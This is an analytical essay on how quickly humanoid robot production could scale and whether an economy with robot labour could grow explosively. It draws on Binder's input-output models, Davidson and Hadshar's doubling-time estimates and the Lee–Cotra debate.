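Forecasts for the whole industry have been more accurate than Tesla's. Bank of America predicted 18,000 humanoid shipments for 2025, close to Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000. So although Tesla's record is a good reason to discount its targets, it is a weaker reason to expect the industry as a whole to grow slowly.

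### Twelve doublings

Suppose the industry had to go from 20,000 robots a year, slightly more than the humanoid output of 2025, to 100 million, which is about the number of cars the world makes. The number of doublings is

$$\log_2 \frac{100{,}000{,}000}{20{,}000} \approx 12.3$$

This takes about 12 years at one doubling a year, or about 4 years at one doubling every four months. Starting from 50,000 instead would save only slightly more than one doubling.

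| Doubling time | Years to 100 million a year | Precedent for the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | faster than any wartime case in this table |
| 5.4 months | 5.5 | US synthetic rubber, Second World War |
| 6 months | 6 | humanoids, 2022–2025 |
| 8 months | 8 | US fighter planes, Second World War |
| 10 months | 10 | four-legged robots, 2022–2025 |
| 1 year | 12 | Tesla's cars in many of its years |

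The wartime rates come from the growth in annual output that Denain and Rivière report. Wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, which might not happen with robots. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth more than any earlier product, so companies might spend even more to remove each obstacle.

The supply of reducers is one obstacle to building humanoids in large numbers. Reducers are sets of gears that let a small, fast motor turn a joint slowly and forcefully. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, or more if each hand has many motors. Current output of two common types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. Production would have to grow 200-fold to supply 100 million a year. Making reducers requires micrometre precision but no clean room, and Denain and Rivière think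 output could plausibly rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

New factories also take time to build. China can finish a rushed project in six to nine months, while Western countries usually need more than two years. If useful robots created a surge in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think industry could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

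Those estimates assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion without help from the new robots. Virtual workers could plan factories, negotiate with suppliers and diagnose production problems, so the expansion might take less time than estimated, though they couldn't make concrete set much faster.

### Converting car factories

Factories that already exist could save some of this time. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that American car companies switched to planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. The world now makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing around 1,500 kg, while a humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If half of that capacity by weight could go into robots, annual output would be

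$$\frac{90{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}500 \times 0.5}{80} \approx 840 \text{ million}$$

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might take less than five years. He notes that without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if production doubled every year. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a wider range of 100 million to a billion.

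Weight is a poor measure of how many robots a car factory could make, because much of a car's weight is in simple parts, while much of the difficulty of building a robot is in its joints. Denain and Rivière instead compared output per square foot of factory floor. They discounted Agility's production target and calculated that a humanoid factory would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, while car factories make about 0.1 cars. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield around 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

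Building 80 million robots a year, with 20 reducers each, would take 1.6 billion reducers a year. The world now makes about 17 million a year of the three main types. Car companies have machinists and gear-cutting equipment that could help, but someone would still have to build the precision production lines.

Tesla is now trying to convert car production space to robots. It removed its Model S and Model X lines in 46 days to make room for a line designed to build up to a million robots a year, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). The rest of the conversion appears to be slower. Most of the equipment is in place, but Musk says Tesla still has to sort out about 10,000 parts and production details, and Chinese limits on exports of rare-earth magnets are holding back supply.

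Converting car plants to make robots helps most in the West, where refitting a plant takes 6 to 10 months and building a new one takes years. Conversion makes a doubling about every six months more plausible. The industry would still have to go through most of the twelve doublings, because suppliers of reducers, magnets and sensors would need to grow almost as much as they would without conversion.

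### How quickly a robot pays for itself

Companies will finance all this only if robots earn back their cost. Binder considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

This is a favourable case. If a robot costs $P$, works $h$ hours a day, produces a fraction $q$ of what a person would, replaces labour that costs $w$ an hour and needs $m$ a day in upkeep, it pays for itself after

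$$\frac{P}{h\,q\,w - m}$$

days. Suppose it does a third as much as a person and works 16 hours a day. It then earns $160 a day instead of $720 and takes about six months to pay for itself.

Todd allows a third of a robot's purchase price each year for maintenance, or about $27 a day, which raises the payback time to seven and a half months. He assumes that a robot working continuously lasts three years, so even with maintenance it would earn back its price almost five times.

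| Robot costing $30,000 | Earnings per day after upkeep | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Human output, 24 hours a day, no repairs | $720 | 6 weeks |
| A third of human output, 16 hours a day, no repairs | $160 | 6 months |
| The same with repairs | $133 | 7.5 months |
| The same with repairs, replacing $10-an-hour labour | $26 | 3.2 years |

The last robot would wear out before the wages it saved had covered its cost, so local wages matter a great deal. Robots this slow could spread through American warehouses but would not be worth buying in countries where labour is cheap. A breakdown in the first few months would lose the buyer money anywhere.

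The table also leaves out the cost of running the AI. Todd estimated that this could initially be as high as $10 an hour, based on the price of OpenAI's most expensive o1 model. A robot that does a third of a $30-an-hour job earns $10 an hour, so at that cost it would make no profit. Todd expects such costs to fall about threefold a year and become negligible within six years. Binder also expects AI labour to get much cheaper, but the first capable robots might not benefit for a year or two.

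A robot may pay for itself faster than the number of robots can double. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that a $100,000 humanoid doing the work of six ordinary workers would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory's building and machines, which the manufacturer spreads over perhaps ten years. An industry doubling every year has to build a second factory as large as the first within that year, and hurrying makes construction more expensive. They therefore put the initial doubling time at roughly a year.

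### Binder's model of the transition

Binder studies the whole economy instead of the robot industry. He first considers a simple case in which investors put some of today's output into a new sector run entirely by machines. The sector reinvests everything it makes. If $K$ is its stock of capital, $Y$ is today's yearly output and $s$ is the share of that output invested, then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + sY$$

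where $g$ is the self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which an economy's machines could produce more of themselves if all output were reinvested. Starting from nothing, the sector reaches

$$K(t) = \frac{sY}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes $\kappa$ dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, that happens when $K = \kappa Y$, after

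$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{g\kappa}{s}\right)$$

The United States invests about 13% of GDP in physical capital such as buildings and equipment. Binder finds that the economy would double in about five years with that share, and in about twelve with only 0.1% of GDP. Setting $g$ to 0.6 a year and $\kappa$ to 3, roughly the US values, gives 4.5 and 12.5 years.

The share matters so little because the new sector grows exponentially. With 130 times less investment, the sector starts 130 times smaller, but about seven extra doublings of 14 months each make up the difference. The self-reproduction rate matters much more. If $g$ were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the economy would take 7 years to double with the larger investment and 23 years with the smaller one.

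This simple version treats the economy as if it made one all-purpose good. But investors can't turn restaurant meals into machine tools, so Binder built a second model with 71 industries. A hypothetical planner decides how much of each industry's output goes to the others, while people keep consuming as much as they do now. No industry can produce more than its existing equipment allows until it receives new equipment.

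Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what a fast-growing economy would need. Electricity output takes longest to double because power stations require a lot of capital and the industry is already large, so other industries have less spare output to put into expanding it.

| Electricity output compared with today | Equipment used as much as now | Equipment running day and night |
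|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The figures assume that new equipment works as soon as it is paid for. With realistic construction times, the first doubling in the right-hand column would take about 4 years instead of 2.4. If people saved only 30% of output and construction delays averaged a full year, it would still take less than 7 years. Tearing down homes and shops for their materials would shorten this by a few months at most, because most are occupied and parts of a house are of little use in a factory.

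In this model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if equipment runs day and night. The figures for the first few years roughly match those Denain and Rivière found by looking at component suppliers, which makes both estimates more credible.

The model probably still underestimates early delays. It assumes that the know-how to automate everything already exists and that no one builds the wrong factory. It also groups all machinery into one industry, so a shortage of precision reducers wouldn't show up as long as the country had enough machinery in total. These problems could easily add a few years, but they are less likely to add decades, because fixing each shortage would be extremely profitable.

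### Whether chips would hold back robots

Computer chips could be an exception. They are made in some of the most complicated factories in the world, and robots would have to compete with virtual workers for the supply of chips. Tesla, for example, plans to put its own AI5 chip in every Optimus robot.

Cotra thinks TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Binder isn't very worried, because in his calculations robots and chips make up a small part of total output, and even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change how fast the economy could grow.

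But a good that makes up a small part of output can still delay everything else if money can't buy more of it quickly. A company that wants ten new chip factories at once needs ten sets of lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. ASML in turn depends on specialised suppliers. The 71 industries in Binder's transition model don't separate chips from other electronics, so the model can't rule out such a shortage.

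The number of chips needed to run robots depends on how much computing each robot uses. Barnett's estimate of the computing power that digital workers would need implies that one H100 chip could run 40 of them. At that rate, 100 million robots would need 2.5 million H100s. If controlling a robot took 40 times as much computing as running an ordinary digital worker, they would need 100 million H100s.

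The trend supports Binder's view. 80,000 Hours reports that AI chip production is doubling roughly every year and that the same chips can run more AI models as algorithms improve. Most of a robot's motor controllers and sensors can also use older kinds of chip that many factories make. A shortage of advanced chips therefore seems likely to limit robot production in the early years, when buyers would pay more for chips to run virtual workers than to control slow robots, but it would probably not prevent large-scale production.

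### People directed by AI

While robots are scarce, people with cameras and earpieces could do more of the physical work under an AI's direction. Davidson and Hadshar call this AI-directed human labour. It needs no advance in robotics, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at the thinking part of the job.

Davidson and Hadshar reach their tenfold increase in physical output by multiplying three effects:

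| Source of the gain | Increase |
|---|---|
| Workers become more productive | about 2 times |
| Firms become better organised | about 3 times |
| Former office workers take manual jobs | about 2 times |

For the first, they cite evidence that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and for the second, evidence that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Multiplying the rounded figures gives 12, and they settle on about 10. They describe the whole analysis as rough.

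The estimate looks too high. The best firms partly owe their lead to better workers, newer machines or stronger brands, so some of the gain is counted twice and some isn't available to other firms. The number of manual workers in the United States also probably couldn't double. On Barnett's figures, it would rise by only about half even if every remote worker switched to manual work. The new manual workers would also need tools and machines, although factories could fit more workers in by running night shifts.

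Multiplying 1.5 for individual workers, 1.5 for firms and 1.26 for the new recruits Barnett expects gives a 2.8-fold rise in output. Even that would help enormously in building the first robot factories. These factories need few people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Finding that many people would be easy, and AI could help to train them.

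Lee agrees that AI could run a whole society by directing people through earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them affordably. He hopes people wouldn't accept this. High wages might persuade them, but workers who dislike the cameras can quit, so the arrangement could spread more slowly than Davidson and Hadshar expect.

### Lee's case for a slower build-up

Lee objects to the idea of a quick build-up of robots mainly because he has written about machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before his discussion with Cotra, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed so useful that he wrote they might soon be everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that they needed more engineering to become reliable and easy to repair,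 and that paying people to maintain them left little profit.

Waymo's driverless cars took a long time for a different reason. Ten years ago their software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Now that the technology works, Waymo still needs years to build up its fleet and get permission to operate in more places.

Humanoids could face both problems. Lee imagines one whose elbow motor wears out after a week, so it has to go back to the factory. In many workplaces, a simpler machine that costs less and breaks less often can already do 90% of the task if a person brings it the parts. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

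The examples are weaker evidence about virtual workers than they seem. Delivering lunch earns very little, so Starship's robots were never in as much demand as a robot that could do most manual jobs would be. Waymo spent much of its time on software, which a virtual worker could help write. If industry could already make 50,000 good robots a year, reaching 100 million in 10 to 20 years would require doubling only every 11 to 22 months, much slower than the recent pace for humanoids.

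Lee's point about repairs is harder to answer. It takes time to discover which parts wear out, and fixing one weak part often reveals the next. Tesla's trouble with its robots' hands and durability fits his prediction. A robot that lasted a week and earned $160 a day would bring in about $1,100 before it broke, so adding factory space would not make it worth buying.

Cotra thinks the AI that controls robots is a bigger obstacle than their bodies. If she is right, companies are already increasing production of bodies that would become useful once the AI improved. She asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a trend of annual doubling if everyone agreed the bodies were good enough. He accepted that manufacturing costs become predictable once production takes off, but said repairability would remain a separate problem.

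Their forecasts concern self-sufficient AI, which could survive without people and is a much later milestone than mass production of robots.

| Forecaster | When AI becomes self-sufficient |
|---|---|
| Cotra | more likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee | less than a 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10–20% chance of never |

Part of the gap arises because Cotra also thinks very intelligent AI might invent tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, that would make ordinary robots unnecessary. Lee doubts that such inventions would come quickly.

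They mostly agree about what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids produced and how well general-purpose robot AI works when its surroundings change. If that AI stopped improving, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She would also like someone to map every step of making chips and power, and count the people AI still depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions today.

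Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially how much they cost and how easily people can repair them. He considers humanoids the best early warning because specialised robots can spread widely while still needing a person for the last 1% of each job. If the number of humanoids rose rapidly, that would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Cotra would count any kind of machine that took over more of the work.

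The number of humanoid robots is rising rapidly, but Lee has reason not to change his mind yet, because a robot in a theme park can spend much of its time being repaired without anyone losing much money. Counterpoint expects clearer growth in logistics, consumer electronics and car supply chains in the first half of 2027. Repeat orders from those industries would be much better evidence that the robots last long enough to pay for themselves.

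## How fast an economy with robot labour could grow

If the robots last and factories can build them in large numbers, the only premise left to establish is premise 5, that an economy able to manufacture its own labour grows explosively. Statistics on today's industries can help test this premise, because whether it holds depends mainly on how long machines take to make more machines.

### Why a fixed workforce limits growth

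Suppose a workshop that makes machine tools has $100 of machines. They make $90 of new machines a year, and $8 of the old ones wear out. If the owner keeps everything the workshop makes, it has $182 of machines after a year. But if the number of workers stays the same, each worker now has almost twice as many machines to run, so the new machines add less to output than the old ones did.

A common textbook assumption is that, with a fixed workforce, output rises with the cube root of the amount of machinery. Having eight times as many machines then only doubles output, while the number of machines wearing out rises eightfold.

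| Machines in use | New machines per year | Lost to wear per year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $90 | $8 | 82% |
| $800 | $180 | $64 | 14.5% |
| $3,800 | $302 | $304 | about 0% |

The workshop stops growing at about 38 times its starting number of machines and 3.4 times its starting output, even though the owner has reinvested everything. After that, it can grow only with better technology or more people. Similarly, in standard growth theory, rich countries need new ideas to keep growing.

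Real economies don't reinvest nearly so much. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder attributes this low reinvestment to the shortage of workers.

If the workshop could also make its own operators, every new machine would come with one. Each additional $100 of machines would then produce as much as the first $100.

### The self-reproduction rate with one good

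Let $m$ be the value of new machines that each dollar of machines makes in a year, $\delta$ the share that wears out and $s$ the share of output that the owner reinvests. The stock of machines, now including the robots that operate them, grows at the rate

$$g = sm - \delta$$

If the owner reinvests everything, the workshop grows by 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82, or 82% a year. This is its self-reproduction rate. It is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it for an economy with many goods.

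If people consume half the output, growth is 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37, or 37% a year. This is less than half the growth rate when all the output is reinvested, because the same $8 of machines wears out either way. The workshop would grow by 30% a year if it reinvested about 42% of its output, and by 10% if it reinvested a fifth.

These percentages assume that new machines start work at the end of the year. If each one starts as soon as it is finished, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is

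$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g}$$

Binder gives his results as continuous rates. At a continuous rate of 0.82, the workshop doubles in about 10 months, compared with about 14 months at 82% annual growth. The threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, is a continuous rate of 0.26.

### Binder's estimate for a whole economy

A real economy needs hundreds of goods, and a shortage of one can hold back the others. For *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder used 2017 US tables covering 398 industries, along with government data on how much equipment each industry has, how fast it wears out and how many hours factories run. He then looked for the highest rate $g$ at which all the industries could grow together while supplying each other:

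$$x_i = \sum_j \left(a_{ij} + d_{ij} + g\,b_{ij}\right)x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of good $i$. For each dollar of output, industry $j$ uses up $a_{ij}$ of good $i$ as material and $d_{ij}$ to replace worn-out equipment. It also needs a stock $b_{ij}$ of the good as equipment, so growing at rate $g$ takes another $g\,b_{ij}$ a year. In the one-good workshop, $a$ is 0, $d$ is 8/90 and $b$ is 100/90, so $g$ is again 0.82.

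The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging, but he was projecting only five years ahead, for an ordinary economy.

Binder added two industries, one making robots and one running data centres. He assumed that a $30,000 robot working almost around the clock replaces four full-time workers, and that an AI worker needs about as much computing power as the human brain, based on a rough estimate for the brain. If factories also run day and night, with pauses for maintenance, the self-reproduction rate is 0.788 a year and output doubles in less than 11 months. If factories keep their present hours, the rate is 0.56 and doubling takes 15 months. Data from other rich countries give similar results.

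In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% to 17% of output, and construction from just under 5% to almost 20%. Robot manufacturing would make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%.

### What would slow it down

The cost of robots and chips matters more than Binder suggests in his 2026 essay. In his tables, if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the economy takes 18 months to double.

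A slow robot raises the cost of each unit of work, as an expensive one does. A $30,000 robot that works at a third of a person's speed for 16 hours a day costs 4.5 times as much per unit of work as the one Binder assumes. The computing requirement is even less certain. The estimate he uses has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase is far from the worst case.

Construction delays also matter more in a fast-growing economy, because everything else has grown by the time a new factory opens. If $g_0$ is the growth rate without delays and every investment takes $\tau$ years to become useful, a simplified version of the effect is

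$$g = g_0\,e^{-g\tau}$$

With $g_0$ at 0.79 and a delay of six months, $g$ is about 0.59, close to the 0.58 from Binder's full model. The delay is about half the construction time, because builders use some of the materials near the end. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months.

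Mining would get harder as companies used up the best deposits. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% now. Binder estimates that mining a tonne of copper would take twice as much equipment as it does today by the time the economy was five times its present size. But mining is a small industry, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. He estimates that worse metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

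Oil is a bigger problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises the objection that producing 30 times as much GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. Binder's figures support this for oil. Companies could recover about 1,500 billion more barrels with current technology, but building an economy five times as large would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

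An economy that switched entirely to electricity would grow more slowly, because solar and nuclear power need more equipment than fossil fuels. At the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is probably too high because, as Binder acknowledges, four hours of storage wouldn't power a factory through the night.

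Finally, people would consume some of the output. Economists often estimate how much with a model in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. The resulting growth rate is

$$g_c = \frac{g-\rho}{\eta}$$

where $\rho$ is how heavily people discount the future and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Setting $\rho$ to 0.1 and $\eta$ to 1.5 turns a rate of 0.59 into 0.33, close to the 0.32 in Binder's summary.

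| Effects included, each added to those above | Rate per year | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories running day and night | 0.85 | 10 months | 134% |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 120% |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months | 101% |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 80% |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 38% |

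Even the last row is above the 30% threshold. But the third row understates how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth, since Binder's separate estimates for solar and nuclear power are well below 0.70. Starting from 0.45 for solar power and applying the same delays and consumption gives a rate of about 0.20, or 22% a year. If robots and computing also cost ten times as much, and the effects roughly multiply, growth is only about 10% a year.

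So even with full automation, explosive growth depends on robots being reasonably cheap, and on people either reinvesting most of the output or finding better ways to produce things. Still, 10% a year is more than three times today's growth rate.

### Better ways to produce things

All these figures assume that robots would use the production methods of American industry in 2017. Binder considers this conservative, because companies designed those methods for human workers and their wages. In a follow-up analysis, he let the methods change but assumed no new inventions, and estimated a self-reproduction rate of between 1 and 2 a year. Output would then double every four to eight months.

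Some of the gain comes from no longer building things that only people need, such as offices and drivers' cabs. Binder is most confident about this part, which would raise the rate to about 0.88 if construction were also fast. AI could also run ordinary factories as well as the best ones are run now. Companies could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years makes little sense if the economy doubles every year.

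Old production methods could also speed up growth. Over the past 70 years manufacturers have replaced workers with machinery, which saves wages but means that each tonne of steel requires more equipment. If robot labour were cheap, a company might do better with a mill that used many workers and little machinery, as mills did in 1947. Binder allowed his model to use methods from five different years. Combined with the other changes, this raised the rate to between 1.7 and 1.8.

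This top figure is the least certain, because a product made in 1947 may not be good enough for a modern factory. Binder also didn't recalculate the effects of resource depletion, and energy could be a serious problem. In a similar calculation that left out offices and other things only people need, replacing fossil fuels with today's solar panels reduced the rate from 1.15 to 0.48. A range of 1 to 2 therefore seems to require either a lot of fossil fuel or better solar technology.

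### Davidson and Hadshar on robot doubling times

Davidson and Hadshar based their initial doubling time of about a year partly on how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. They reached a similar figure by comparing what factories produce with the value of their equipment. In 2022 US manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital. At that rate, if all the output were new capital, the capital stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

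However, the appendix to Davidson and Hadshar's note ends with a less definite "few years". Their agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the factory method, and because both analyses assume that AI can do all the work.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up later, because industries usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. They estimate that the cost would halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The historical figure for the economy as a whole is about three doublings.

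Suppose robots start out doubling once a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on:

$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 6 \text{ years}$$

If the acceleration continued, the number of robots would mathematically become infinite within six years, so something has to limit it. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate that limit. They think robots might eventually double in number in days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks.

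A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that solar power would limit the pace, because panels must first produce as much energy as it took to make them, which takes today's panels about a year. Binder has since worked out a flimsy design, meant to last only one year, that could produce the energy used to make it in about ten days. Including the factories and delays, he estimates that such a power system could double in ten days to a month. Nobody has built one, and it relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make on a large scale. Doubling every few days therefore looks too fast for a solar-powered economy, and doubling every few weeks would require much more than cheaper robots.

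### Objections

The early growth rate matters more for premise 5 than the ultimate speed limit, but there are several objections to the idea that even the early rate could last. One objection is that some tasks will always need people. If one task in 20 did, the economy would run out of workers once it had grown 20-fold, but Binder expects engineers to have automated those tasks by then.

But each further doubling would require halving the human share of the work again, from 5% to 2.5%, then to 1.25%. An economy that doubled every year would have to halve that share every year. If the last few per cent proved very hard to automate, explosive growth would end after four or five doublings.

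People may also prefer humans for some jobs, such as babysitting or singing. Even if factories made 20 times as many toys, a babysitter couldn't look after 20 times as many children. Human services would therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect economists call cost disease. Binder accepts this but argues that it wouldn't stop factories from building more factories.

The reply works for physical output but less well for GDP, which weighs goods and services by their prices. If goods make up half of GDP and human services the other half, doubling the output of goods while services stay the same raises GDP by 50%. If goods have fallen to 20% of GDP, the same doubling raises it by only 20%, which is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

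However, GDP also includes new machines and factories. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which is 52% growth a year. If investment stayed at half of GDP and grew that fast, it would add about 26 percentage points to GDP growth, even if people consumed only human services and those didn't grow. This argument is weaker if machines get so cheap that their share of GDP shrinks. Premise 5 is therefore better supported as a claim about physical output than about GDP.

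Demand might also run out, since people need only so many cars and other goods. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, so this demand would sustain only a few years of explosive growth. After that, much of the demand would have to come from new products or from competition between companies and countries.

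Competition between countries could be a powerful motive to keep reinvesting. If two countries start out equal with a self-reproduction rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A government worried about its rival's weapons factories might keep investing long after its citizens had all the goods they wanted.

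Governments could also decide to prevent the growth. Binder expects regulation to slow it but probably not to stop it everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer than its neighbours within a few years. This seems right over several decades, but in the early years a small country would depend on imported chips and machine tools, so a few governments acting together could probably hold it back.

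Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's (2026) *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, and commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because input-output tables can show what factories can produce but can't be used to predict what voters and governments will allow.

### What economists' models assume

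Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that this is a claim about technology, not economics. He is mostly right about the best-known forecasts of slow growth.

Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, estimated that year that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade. Binder, a critic, says Acemoglu essentially assumed that AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level. If that is accurate, the estimate leaves out full automation, so it has no bearing on its effects.

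Jones and Tonetti do consider much more capable AI. In their model, producing goods and ideas takes many tasks that depend on each other, and the slowest tasks, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. Suppose a project has 100 steps that each take an hour. If machines do 50 of them instantly, the project still takes 50 hours, but if they do 99, it takes one hour. Most of the speedup comes from automating the last few steps. For this reason, Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

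The resulting forecasts are very slow by Binder's standards. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) summarises them as AI raising output by 4% by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps becoming detectable some time after 2100. The model allows for explosive growth but delays the automation that would cause it. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

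Jones and Tonetti's historical findings even give some support to premise 5. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If machines did every task, slow human improvement would no longer hold the economy back.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that full automation is possible. Once the economy has automated every task that growth depends on, output rises in proportion to computing power and labour, roughly

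$$Y = \alpha C + \beta L$$

where $C$ is computing power and $L$ is human labour. With a fixed number of people, the first term eventually dominates, so output grows about as fast as computing power does. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. The work that Restrepo leaves to people doesn't slow growth, so his model is compatible with explosive growth if the economy can keep expanding computing power by 30% a year or more, which depends on the chip factories and power stations in calculations like Binder's.

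Trammell and Korinek come closest to endorsing premise 5, since in their analysis automating production is enough for dramatic growth. They leave open whether wages would rise or fall, because output would grow explosively while workers' share of it fell sharply. The effect on wages would depend partly on how much natural resources limited production.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also take seriously the possibility that full automation would lead to explosive growth. As Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains, they weigh the arguments on both sides, including objections based on regulation, the difficulty of developing capable AI and shortages of other inputs, but don't estimate how much each factor would change the growth rate.
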